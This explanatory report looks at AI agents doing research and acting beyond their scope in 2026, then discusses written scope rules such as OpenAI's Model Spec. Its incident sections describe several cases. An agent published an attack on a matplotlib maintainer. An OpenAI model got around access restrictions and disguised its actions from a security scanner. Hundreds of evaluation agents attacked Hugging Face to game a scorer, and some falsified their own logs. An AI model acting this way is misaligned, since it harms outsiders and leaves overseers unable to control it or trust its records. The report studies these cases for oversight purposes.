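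They recruited 43 researchers and assigned each of them an idea at random from within their preferred topics. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the agent. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper, and they could adjust details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who again didn't know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. These are the average scores out of 10:

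| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Agent ideas, before | Agent ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The agent's ideas fell significantly more in score than the human ideas on all four criteria. They also ended up lower on every criterion, but that difference isn't statistically significant when each project counts once. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the agent's proposals, but it leaves open whether those proposals were worse than the human ones.

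Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed the method would work. When they had results to read, they noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures, high costs and methods that barely improved on a simple alternative. The agent was also worse at planning work that people could afford. Six of its ideas called for human evaluators, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

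Some other differences could have affected the result. The researchers spent 94 hours on the agent's ideas and 113 on the human ones, and different reviewers scored the ideas before and after. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so the result may not apply to other fields.

For teams that approve agents' proposals, the averages are less worrying than the weak relationship between the scores given before and after the projects were carried out. The agent ideas that reviewers had found most exciting beforehand tended to do somewhat worse. Hiding who wrote each proposal wouldn't solve this, because managers could still be persuaded by one that merely reads well. A fairer test would be to carry out a random sample of the proposals, including some that nobody liked.

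### What newer models have done

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and later models are much better at running experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce published results from the original code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later.

Agents have also beaten human experts at some research tasks with a fixed score. Kirgis and colleagues' examples include optimising small language models and using weaker models to train stronger ones.

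Progress on open-ended questions is harder to judge. Conferences have accepted some papers by AI systems, but Kirgis and colleagues explain why acceptance is weak evidence. A developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Acceptance also depends partly on luck. Experiments at NeurIPS found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

### What "leads" means at Anthropic

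In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the main levels:

- AL0: no AI takes part. The next levels cover limited assistance.
- AL3, "collaborates": the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
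- AL4, "leads": the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: the AI identifies a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without human involvement.

Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

A person still supplies the prompt at AL4, so "leads" describes how the agent carries out a study better than how the study starts. An agent told to "find out why this training run is unstable" could be leading if it does the rest, even though it didn't decide that the instability was worth investigating. In Castelfranchi's terms, this is executive autonomy. Only AL5 clearly includes choosing the question.

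Anthropic's own models made the ratings. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level. Models may overrate what other copies of themselves achieved, and work records may show more clearly that an agent finished a task than that a person had to rescue it.

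The jump may also look larger than it was, because a scale with steps can exaggerate a gradual change. If much of the work was just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised a quarter of it to that level. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor key metrics. They could start by having people grade a random sample of the same tasks.

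OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days before the index, gives a similar picture of the company's own research. It announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

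OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. This measure probably understates planning, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while the code for a new one takes thousands of lines. Still, the result is consistent with the company's account of who makes the decisions. OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is an automated researcher. According to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*, it could generate research questions with less human supervision.

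METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to internal data and staff. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, mainly by helping human researchers.

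### Does a clear score explain where proposals succeed?

The three experiments divided the work differently:

| | Alignment failures | Unpublished papers | Research ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question | People | People | People chose the topic |
| Who proposed the method | Agents | Agents | An agent or a human expert |
| Who ran it | Agents | Agents | People |
| Who or what judged it | Benchmarks, after every attempt | AI reviewers along the way, experts at the end | Experts at the end |
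| Result for the agents | Beat human ideas that had one attempt | Both papers rejected | Ratings fell more than for human ideas |

The agents' proposals succeeded where a score quickly showed which ones worked. The first two experiments used the same model, so a difference in models can't explain why one went well and the other badly. The failing tests in Carlini's compiler project guided agents in a similar way.

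A score helps largely because it makes a poor average harmless. Suppose only one proposal in 50 is any good. A team that carries out a single proposal has a 2% chance of picking a good one. If it can try *n* proposals and recognise the good ones, and each has a probability *q* of being good, the chance of finding at least one is

*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

With 150 attempts, that comes to about 95%. Each idea in the study by Si and colleagues got one attempt, so its weaknesses counted in full. The alignment agents could make hundreds of dull or mistaken proposals without lowering their result, because the leaderboard kept the best one.

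But a score is useful only if it separates better proposals from worse ones and each attempt takes little time and compute. Training a small model for half an hour meets both conditions. The agents working on the unpublished papers got ratings from AI reviewers round after round, but the ratings barely moved, and an agent can't use "weak reject" to choose which of two experiments to run next.

The standards also differed, because the alignment agents only had to raise a score and could use a familiar technique, while the graders of the unpublished papers wanted something new. Many of the winning alignment methods might also fail a conference review for lack of originality. A direct test would be to give two groups of agents the question about unexpected data, but let only one group submit its detectors for scoring on hidden datasets. If that group produced much better detectors, the scoring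 would explain the difference.

Building a good score is a large part of the research. Chen and colleagues found that agents that optimised a single benchmark didn't produce methods that worked more generally, so they used several and kept another hidden. For many problems, nobody knows how to build such a set of benchmarks, and a faster search could just produce convincing mistakes sooner. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that research on these problems could look compelling and still contain errors that neither people nor agents notice.

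The same reasoning applies outside research. An agent can propose 150 versions of an error message, and a team can test them on small groups of users and keep the best. The support manager in the complaints example can't test 150 refund policies on her customers, so she needs each proposal to be good before she accepts it. Agents have shown much less ability to make consistently good proposals.

None of the three experiments tested whether an agent can choose a question worth answering. Anthropic's index records no work at the level where the AI would choose the question, and OpenAI leaves that choice to people. The closest evidence still comes from the weeks when the AI Village's agents picked their own goals and produced handbooks with few known readers.

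## Agents that went beyond their scope in 2026

The agents that wrote unread handbooks in the AI Village wasted little besides computing time, but three other cases from 2026 affected people who had nothing to do with the agents. In these cases, agents went beyond their scope, meaning the tasks, resources and side effects that somebody had authorised. In February, an agent published an attack on a volunteer who had declined its code. In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model that kept working around limits on its access. The same month, during a test of their hacking skills, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

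### MJ Rathbun and the matplotlib project

On February 10, 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun announced on its blog that it had submitted its first pull request to matplotlib, a Python charting library maintained by volunteers. In a later statement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent's anonymous operator said they had told it to act as an autonomous scientific coder, finding bugs in science-related open-source projects, fixing them and opening pull requests. The agent ran on OpenClaw, set its own reminders to look for projects and answer comments, and had instructions to blog often about its work.

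The operator therefore set the objective, and the agent chose and carried out the tasks. The operator approved nothing in advance, so the only approval came from the maintainers of each project that received the code.

For matplotlib, the agent picked an improvement that the maintainers had already described, which was to replace one function for combining arrays with faster alternatives. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026) describes how the agent wrote a script to replace all 52 uses of the function across 20 files. The project's automatic checks failed almost immediately because the replacement treated arrays of some shapes differently.

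Willison (2026) points out in *12th February 2026* that Matplotlib's maintainers had labelled the improvement a "Good first issue". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, explains that he had found the improvement himself and wanted to give a new programmer an easy way into the project. He spent longer describing and benchmarking it than he would have needed to make the change. He says he closed the agent's pull request because an agent gains nothing from that kind of introduction, and because Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code to limit the work that falls on its volunteers.

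After further discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile. They would have rejected the code whoever wrote it. A reader of Shambaugh's post objected that he should have given this reason in the first place to avoid the dispute, and that a human contributor would have wasted the same effort. The objection is partly right, but the maintainers hadn't reached that conclusion when Shambaugh closed the request, and a human beginner would at least have learned something from the attempt.

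The maintainers wanted someone else to do the work the agent proposed, which the agent could have learned by finding out what the label was for. The work also later turned out not to be worth doing, but the agent couldn't have learned that by reading, because nobody had worked it out yet.

### The article about Shambaugh

The agent responded with an article of about 1,100 words and linked to it in the pull request discussion. In the article, quoted by 404 Media, the agent complained that Shambaugh had closed the request because he "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", not because the code was faulty, and accused him of gatekeeping. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, the agent had researched Shambaugh before writing the article, and he disputed some of its claims.

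Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its article. This is only his impression, but it suggests the attack could have done real damage to someone less prepared. The agent later published an apology, which Longterm Wiki preserves, admitting it had "crossed a line", but the original article stayed online.

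The operator says they supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also says nobody reviewed the article before it went up. (One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but a "not" seems to be missing, given the context.) After the agent passed on the negative reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally, then left it running until six days after the article appeared.

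The agent had therefore been bringing at least some of these exchanges to a person, who told it to stop. Anthropic's backlog team, by contrast, taught agents which decisions to bring to a human. An agent that reports too much is annoying, but the operator could have asked this one to report only disputes.

#### Did the agent act alone?

404 Media was sceptical of claims about autonomous agents in general, and noted that people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for them. In the post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Shambaugh gives his own odds for what happened here:

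- 75% that the agent wrote and published the article without the operator directing or approving it
- 20% that the operator directed or approved it
- 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent

In an earlier post in the same series, Shambaugh used GitHub records to show that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours into that period. He also thinks the research and writing happened too fast for a person, and that the style doesn't match the operator's. But the operator is anonymous, could have messaged the agent at any point in those 59 hours, and may have invented parts of the story.

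His odds seem reasonable, but the speed and style of the article mostly count against the third possibility. A model would have written just as fast and in the same style if the operator had asked it to attack Shambaugh. The evidence for distinguishing the first two possibilities is largely the operator's word, along with the apology and the lack of further attacks, both of which Shambaugh thinks would have been unlikely from a troll.

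#### The personality file

At the start of each session, an OpenClaw agent reads SOUL.md, a file that describes its personality. The operator's copy called the agent a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to hold strong opinions, support free speech and not back down when it was right. It also contained an instruction, in cruder language, not to be nasty.

Instructions in the file allowed the agent to edit it. The operator doesn't know when some of the more combative lines appeared, so the agent may have added them itself. If it did, its personality drifted, and its behaviour could have got worse without any change to its goal of fixing scientific software.

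Shambaugh is struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains no jailbreak and no instruction to harm anyone. He and others suspect that its lines about strong opinions and free speech prompted the attack, which is plausible but untested. Someone could test this by restarting the agent from the moment of the rejection, a hundred times with this file and a hundred times with OpenClaw's default, and comparing the number of hostile articles.

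#### What was missing

More context would have helped the agent choose a better task. A clearer role would also have helped, because the operator had made it a scientific coder without matplotlib's agreement. An operator can authorise an agent to offer code to another project, but only that project's maintainers can decide whether to accept the agent as a contributor.

The most important gap was that nobody had to approve what the agent published on its own site. Matplotlib's maintainers had to approve code before it entered the library, which kept the unwanted change out. The operator's instruction to blog often about its work and its exchanges on GitHub arguably even covered the article. Like the AI Village agents that emailed strangers, this agent could involve an outsider without anyone's consent. If the operator had reviewed only the posts that named a person, the agent could have continued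 fixing code unsupervised and the article would probably never have appeared.

### OpenAI's long-running model

The second case began with a specific task instead of a broad objective. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one, which had also disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, often kept trying.

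In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a new way to lower the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) towards the end of training, which significantly improved the result. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, and opened a public pull request.

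The conflict between the two instructions explains only part of this. A new employee might also follow the contest's rules by mistake, but on finding GitHub blocked, they would probably take it as a sign that the company didn't want the results there, and ask.

OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other participants had already read it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The work in the request was evidently good, and the other participants benefited from it, but OpenAI lost the choice of whether and when to publish. Cursor could let its agents make small changes outside their scope because version control can reverse them, whereas closing the request could not undo the disclosure to rivals.

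In another case, OpenAI asked the model to solve a problem, and the model noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions. It tried to obtain those solutions. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and tried again. It did not hide this from the user and explained in its comments that it was avoiding the scanner.

#### Monitoring the whole sequence

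OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately isn't enough when a model works for days, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence has a result nobody would approve. Suppose the kitchen appliance company lets its complaints agent issue refunds of up to £20 without asking. The agent could give one customer £100 by issuing five £20 refunds, and a check on individual refunds would pass all five.

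OpenAI paused the model and made several changes before restoring access to it. It turned the observed failures into new tests. It had found that its models tended to lose track of their instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. A new monitor reads the record of a session as it develops and can pause the session if the model seems to be getting around a limit. The monitor also alerts the user, who inspects the session and decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI also made these long sessions easier to inspect.

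OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and that everything they missed was of low severity.

Some of the examples seem more serious than that label suggests. In one, the model explored its user's other machines and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, and the command failed only because it timed out. An assessment of severity should probably consider what would have happened if the command had worked.

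The test is also less demanding than it sounds, because OpenAI built the safeguards in response to these incidents and then tested them on similar situations. OpenAI doesn't report the number of replays, the detection rate or the false alarm rate, though it says that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. If a monitor pauses sessions too often, users will start to resume them without looking, which brings back the problem of limited human attention.

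In the July 20 post, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the internal deployment since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. Just over a week before the post, agents in a separate OpenAI evaluation had attacked Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That evaluation used a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof that it broke in. An automatic scorer checks the answer. Some agents received software whose flaw turned out to be impossible to exploit, which the benchmark's developers hadn't intended.

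METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened after OpenAI started tens of thousands of these agents on several models. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, but the isolation had a gap.

1. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a message asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the message board and sent over a thousand messages.
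2. Over the next two days, the agents organised joint projects to fool the scorer.
3. On July 11, one of these projects turned into an attack on Hugging Face. By that afternoon, roughly 700 agents were taking part, and METR estimates that about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack.
4. Many of the runs ended early on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and activity on the board had fallen sharply by the end of July 13.

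In total, about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

#### Why they did it

The agents had taken less than four hours to learn how to produce a correct flag without exploiting the intended flaw, according to Greenblatt (2026), a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

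Hundreds of agents attacked another company to get around a check that, as far as METR understands, OpenAI hadn't implemented. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. In the complaints example, by contrast, the agent paid refunds because it couldn't see the refund policy. Most of what Anthropic recommends for teams, including shared decisions and written roles, gives agents information they lack, so it can't do much about an agent that has the information and goes ahead anyway.

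#### A well-organised team with the wrong goal

The agents on the board handled problems that had held up other groups fairly well. One agent took on the role of coordinator, noticed that too many others were duplicating work, and sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator.

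The agents also developed shared terms for owning a job, putting it on hold, vetoing it and stopping it. Some risked ruining their own result by running experiments that would give the group useful information. Carlini's compiler agents had kept overwriting each other's fixes to the same bug, and Cursor's agents, which had equal status, had avoided the hard parts of building a browser. This group, by contrast, had shared context, roles and a planner, and used them to cheat. Coordination makes a group of agents better at whatever it is trying to do, so evidence that agents work well together doesn't show that they should have more freedom.

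Many agents also studied ways to alter the records of their own actions, because they expected the scorer to read those records. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. Even small falsifications are a problem for the monitoring that OpenAI had just introduced for its long-running model. A monitor that reads the record of a session needs that record to be accurate, so the record has to come from a part of the system that the agent can't change.

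#### How far to trust the investigation

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says the removals didn't affect its conclusions, except in cases it marks. METR also acknowledges that it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, but it stands by its findings.

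The volume of material was a bigger problem, because the investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The reported number of participants and order of events are probably about right, since many messages support them. METR's account of the agents' motives depends more on interpreting their written reasoning, which may not fully match what drove them.

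The investigation also didn't cover OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned remedies. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, according to The Decoder. These would examine whether particular training runs rewarded this sort of behaviour and whether a company's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

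### How often agents do this

The 1,200 agents on the message board were a small minority of those OpenAI started. They made up 6% if there were 20,000 in total, but most of the others may never have come across the board. Of the 1,200 that used it, 700 (58%) joined the attack. That percentage understates how readily they joined, because some had probably finished before the attack began. METR reports that the vast majority of agents active on the board that afternoon took part.

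The first percentage is closer to the chance that an agent picked at random would end up in such a group, and the second is closer to the chance that an agent would go along once it was in one. The 1,200 observations aren't independent, because the agents read each other's messages and some took assignments from the same coordinator.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reportedly counted 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs. The AI Incident Database attributes 17 events to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and describes many as alleged attempts to trick real developers into accepting malicious code. The Institute reportedly detected and contained the activity, and the database records no resulting harm.

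Without the number of runs for each model, those 17 events aren't enough to conclude that Mythos 5 is more prone to this than other models. Counting runs is also more informative than counting actions, since one run that goes wrong can produce several actions. The 8% rate applies to what the Institute was testing, so a company can't assume the same rate for its own agents' sessions, though it also has no good reason to assume that nothing similar will happen.

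Shambaugh turned down a pull request because he recognised the contributor as an agent. A maintainer reviewing code from an agent that hid its purpose would have a much harder job, especially with the review loads measured by He et al.

### Assigned tasks and chosen tasks

Only the matplotlib agent had a broad objective and chose its own tasks. The agents at OpenAI had assigned tasks and widened the means they used to complete them:

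| | MJ Rathbun | Long-running model in the NanoGPT contest | ExploitGym agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned by people | An objective: find and fix bugs in scientific software | A task: train a small model in fewer steps | A task: exploit one flaw in one program |
| Chosen by the agent | The project, the issue and what to publish | Where to post the result and how to get there | Whom to work with and what else to attack |
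| Sign that it was out of scope | A general rule against being nasty | An explicit instruction and blocked access | The assigned task, which agents recognised they were exceeding |
| Outsiders affected | A volunteer maintainer | Other contestants, who benefited | Hugging Face |

For this reason, the OpenAI cases aren't evidence that agents with standing objectives choose bad projects. They do show that an agent assigned a specific task can still go beyond its scope, because the task doesn't specify how to reach the goal. A company that replaced every broad objective with a list of tasks would prevent the kind of mistake MJ Rathbun made in choosing an issue, but not the other kinds.

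A fixed task can also act like a standing objective if it is impossible. An agent's incentive to gather more access normally ends when its task is done, but the ExploitGym agents assigned unexploitable flaws could never finish. They kept proposing new projects to each other, and the projects moved further from the original assignment. People who assign tasks should therefore accept "this can't be done" as an answer. For example, if the support manager asks the complaints agent to confirm the delivery of a parcel that the courier has lost, the agent needs to be able to report failure without being penalized.

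Other lessons apply to both kinds of agent. Instructions can conflict, as the Slack and GitHub instructions did, so an agent needs to know whose instruction takes priority. Approval has to cover everything an agent can do to outsiders, including what it publishes. An agent may knowingly continue to break written rules about its scope, so somebody also has to be able to stop it.

The frequencies are harder to generalize to other deployments. ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, so the agents were already attacking something when they found the board. An agent answering complaints about kettles would have to depart much further from its task to attack another company. MJ Rathbun was a single agent with an unusual personality file.

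### Was misconfiguration to blame?

People set up all three cases badly. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible, and the agents were not fully isolated. OpenAI gave its long-running model a task with conflicting instructions. MJ Rathbun's operator ran an agent with a combative personality, told it not to ask questions and hardly looked at what it did. On this view, the incidents show a need for more careful engineering but are weak evidence about whether agents can be trusted with more freedom.

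This is right about prevention. Closing the gap between the ExploitGym agents would have stopped them from forming a group, and reviewing one blog post would have protected Shambaugh. It also puts the responsibility on people. MJ Rathbun argued in a comment that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt, but MJ Rathbun's own operator could have switched it off on the first day. The account went quiet after Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down.

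But the same faults can lead to different results with different models. OpenAI reports that earlier models in the NanoGPT evaluation gave up on posting to GitHub, while the new model spent an hour looking for a way to do it. This comparison doesn't show whether the new model took the opportunity created by the faulty set-up because it was more persistent or more skilled, since the earlier models gave up sooner and also failed to find a weakness. Either way, a set-up error that was harmless with last year's model may not be harmless with this year's, so a team that upgrades its agent's model should recheck the restrictions around it as well as the quality of its work.

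Misconfiguration is also normal. OpenAI writes that its tests will never perfectly match the conditions in which people use a model. A company that deploys hundreds of agents will get some of their settings wrong, so it needs agents that stop and ask when they find a mistake.

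## Limits on self-directed agents: written scope, staged approval and formal restraint

An agent can stop and ask only if it can tell where its authority ends. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that addresses these limits and train their models to follow it. Other proposals rely less on how the agent interprets a text. Some require a person's approval at fixed points, and others change how the agent calculates which action to take.

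### OpenAI's rules on scope

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, a model that takes on a complex job must share a clear scope of autonomy with the user. The scope defines:

- which sub-goals the model may pursue
- which side effects are acceptable, such as money spent or data accessed, and how to trade them off
- when the model must pause for clarification or approval

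Every scope also needs a shutdown timer, because a standing objective has no natural end. When the time runs out, the model stops acting until somebody confirms a new scope.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model lists its assumptions and limits, including a hotel near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish, and asks whether they are right. If the only suitable hotel then brings the total to $4,100, the model has to ask again, even though most travellers would happily pay the extra $100. OpenAI allows no exceptions, even when going beyond the scope seems to be in the user's interest.

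That strictness makes sense because an agent allowed to exceed its scope whenever it expects the user to benefit is limited only by its own judgement. With that permission, the complaints agent in the invented example would have paid its refunds, since they helped customers. OpenAI also warns against scopes that are too narrow. A user who has to confirm every trivial step may start confirming everything out of habit.

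Some activities, including deception, hacking, acquiring resources and starting sub-agents, need explicit authorisation every time. Sub-agents must work under the same scope and obey the same order to stop. Otherwise, an agent with a £100 limit could start five sub-agents and spend £500. OpenAI recommends recording the scope in a structured form, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that software can enforce it.

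Within its scope, the model should keep side effects small and prefer actions that are easy to reverse. If a user asks it to delete six months of promotional emails, for example, it should offer to archive them instead, so that the user can recover any included by mistake. Before an irreversible step, it should consider making a backup or doing a trial run.

The Spec also prohibits models from adopting goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering computing power, but it lets them consider these things when strictly instrumental to following instructions. Instrumental convergence is a worry about that exception, since it involves an agent that seeks more resources because they would help with its assigned goal. The scope rules partly close this gap by requiring explicit authorisation before an agent acquires resources for any reason.

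These rules leave an agent with a broad objective little room to act without permission. OpenAI tells models never to pursue goals autonomously in ways that aren't "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions." If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say but may not message the colleague itself. An objective such as "reduce complaints about deliveries" doesn't logically dictate sending a letter, issuing a refund or building a new tracking page. A manager who wants the agent to start any of these unasked has to authorise that kind of work in the scope. Otherwise the agent should propose it and wait for approval.

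### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

The rule on scope stayed the same after the change. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the London trip still has the $4,000 and 24-hour limits, and the model must not cross them, even for the user's benefit. In another example, a user gives the model a vague instruction to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means, and customer service explains that only bereaved travellers qualify. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

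Each rule in OpenAI's Model Spec has a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a root rule, but a user can explicitly override a user-level one. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the demotion from root level, but also relays Claude Opus's assessment that it changes nothing in practice, given what users could already do.

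That assessment is probably right when the side effects fall on the user, who can decide what happens to their own inbox, but it is less convincing when they fall on somebody else. MJ Rathbun's operator could waive protection for their own files, but had no right to waive it for the matplotlib maintainers. Other root rules still apply, but they mostly concern serious harm or illegal acts, and a flood of unwanted pull requests is neither.

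thezvi welcomes a new section that requires models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. The revised Spec also tells models not to get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. At root level, they must treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation. This is a sensible precaution for evaluations, since the agents in OpenAI's July test reached the systems of a real company.

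thezvi is less satisfied with the treatment of promises that users make to themselves. A user who has asked the model to prevent impulsive orders of sweets can still get a cake by explicitly overriding that request. He thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly. Likewise, the spending cap protects the support manager from the agent, but if she can lift it with one message on a busy Friday, it doesn't prevent her from making a hasty decision.

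### Anthropic's guidance on unrequested action

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), relies more on judgement than on fixed limits. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally." If a user asks Claude to fix one bug, it should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. If a user asks it to improve the flow of an essay, it shouldn't rewrite the argument. Claude may object to how a user wants something done, but should then do it that way. Anthropic also holds unrequested actions to a higher standard than requested ones.

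Anthropic prefers judgement to fixed rules because rules can't anticipate every situation. But it accepts that clear rules work better when errors would be severe, when judgement may be unreliable, or when flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the agent. By these criteria, a company should write a fixed rule for refunds and let the agent decide how to word an error message. Anthropic lets the companies that deploy Claude restrict its default behaviour, so a strict scope for payments is compatible with Claude's constitution.

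Anthropic writes that failing to help is never automatically safe, which could push an agent with a standing objective to act. But an agent that makes a good proposal and waits is still helping, so this pressure matters mostly when nobody is available to answer.

Anthropic also wants Claude to comply if the company genuinely asks it to pause or stop. Claude can say that it disagrees but shouldn't ignore or undermine the request. Anthropic reasons that doing nothing is rarely harmful and that people need to be able to stop a model. Stopping is harmful mainly when a job is dangerous to leave half done, such as moving customer records between databases. OpenAI deals with such jobs by telling models to plan for a sudden shutdown before they take irreversible steps.

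Under both documents, the agent should report the inaccurate tracking page to somebody. They could lead to different actions if the support manager were unreachable, a wrong delivery date were about to go out to 10,000 customers, and the agent could correct it with a small, reversible change outside its scope. OpenAI's rule requires the agent to leave the date unchanged. Under Anthropic's guidance, the agent has to judge what the company would want, so two copies of Claude might decide differently.

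The strict rule would produce a worse result that morning, but the manager can predict what it will require and check afterwards whether the agent followed it. She can also fix the gap by naming someone else for the agent to ask when she is away.

### A scope for the complaints agent

The support manager could write the following statement:

> Your objective is to reduce complaints about deliveries. You may read complaints, courier records and team documents. You may sort complaints, draft letters and edit the delivery help page, which the support team owns. You may use £10 of computing a day. Ask the support manager before you contact a customer, spend any other money, start another agent or change anything another team owns. Send at most five proposals a day. If you can't tell whether something is allowed, ask. Your authority ends at 6 p.m. on Friday unless the support manager renews it.

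Suppose the agent has three ideas on Monday.

1. The help page gives an old phone number for the courier, and the agent wants to replace it. This is inside the scope, because the support team owns the page and anyone can restore the old number. The agent makes the change.
2. The agent wants to refund £5 postage to each of the 130 customers who complained about the tracking page. This is outside the scope, so it sends the manager a single proposal with the total cost of £650.
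3. The agent wants to add a notice to the help page explaining that the tracking page may mark parcels as delivered two days early. This is unclear.

The statement literally permits the notice, because the agent may edit the help page and wouldn't touch the tracking page. But the notice would publicly announce a fault in another team's system. Logistics may be about to fix it, and some customers may use the notice to claim refunds. The rule about other teams is presumably meant to prevent surprises like this, so the agent should ask before posting it.

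The instruction "If you can't tell, ask" only helps an agent that notices the wording is unclear. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls for models to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects, and those two demands conflict in this case. thezvi complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't show the model what to do in difficult cases.

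After deciding about the notice, the manager could add a rule that the agent must ask before publishing anything about another team's work. But she shouldn't add a rule for every such case, because Lin found at Cursor that agents given long checklists neglected anything that wasn't on them.

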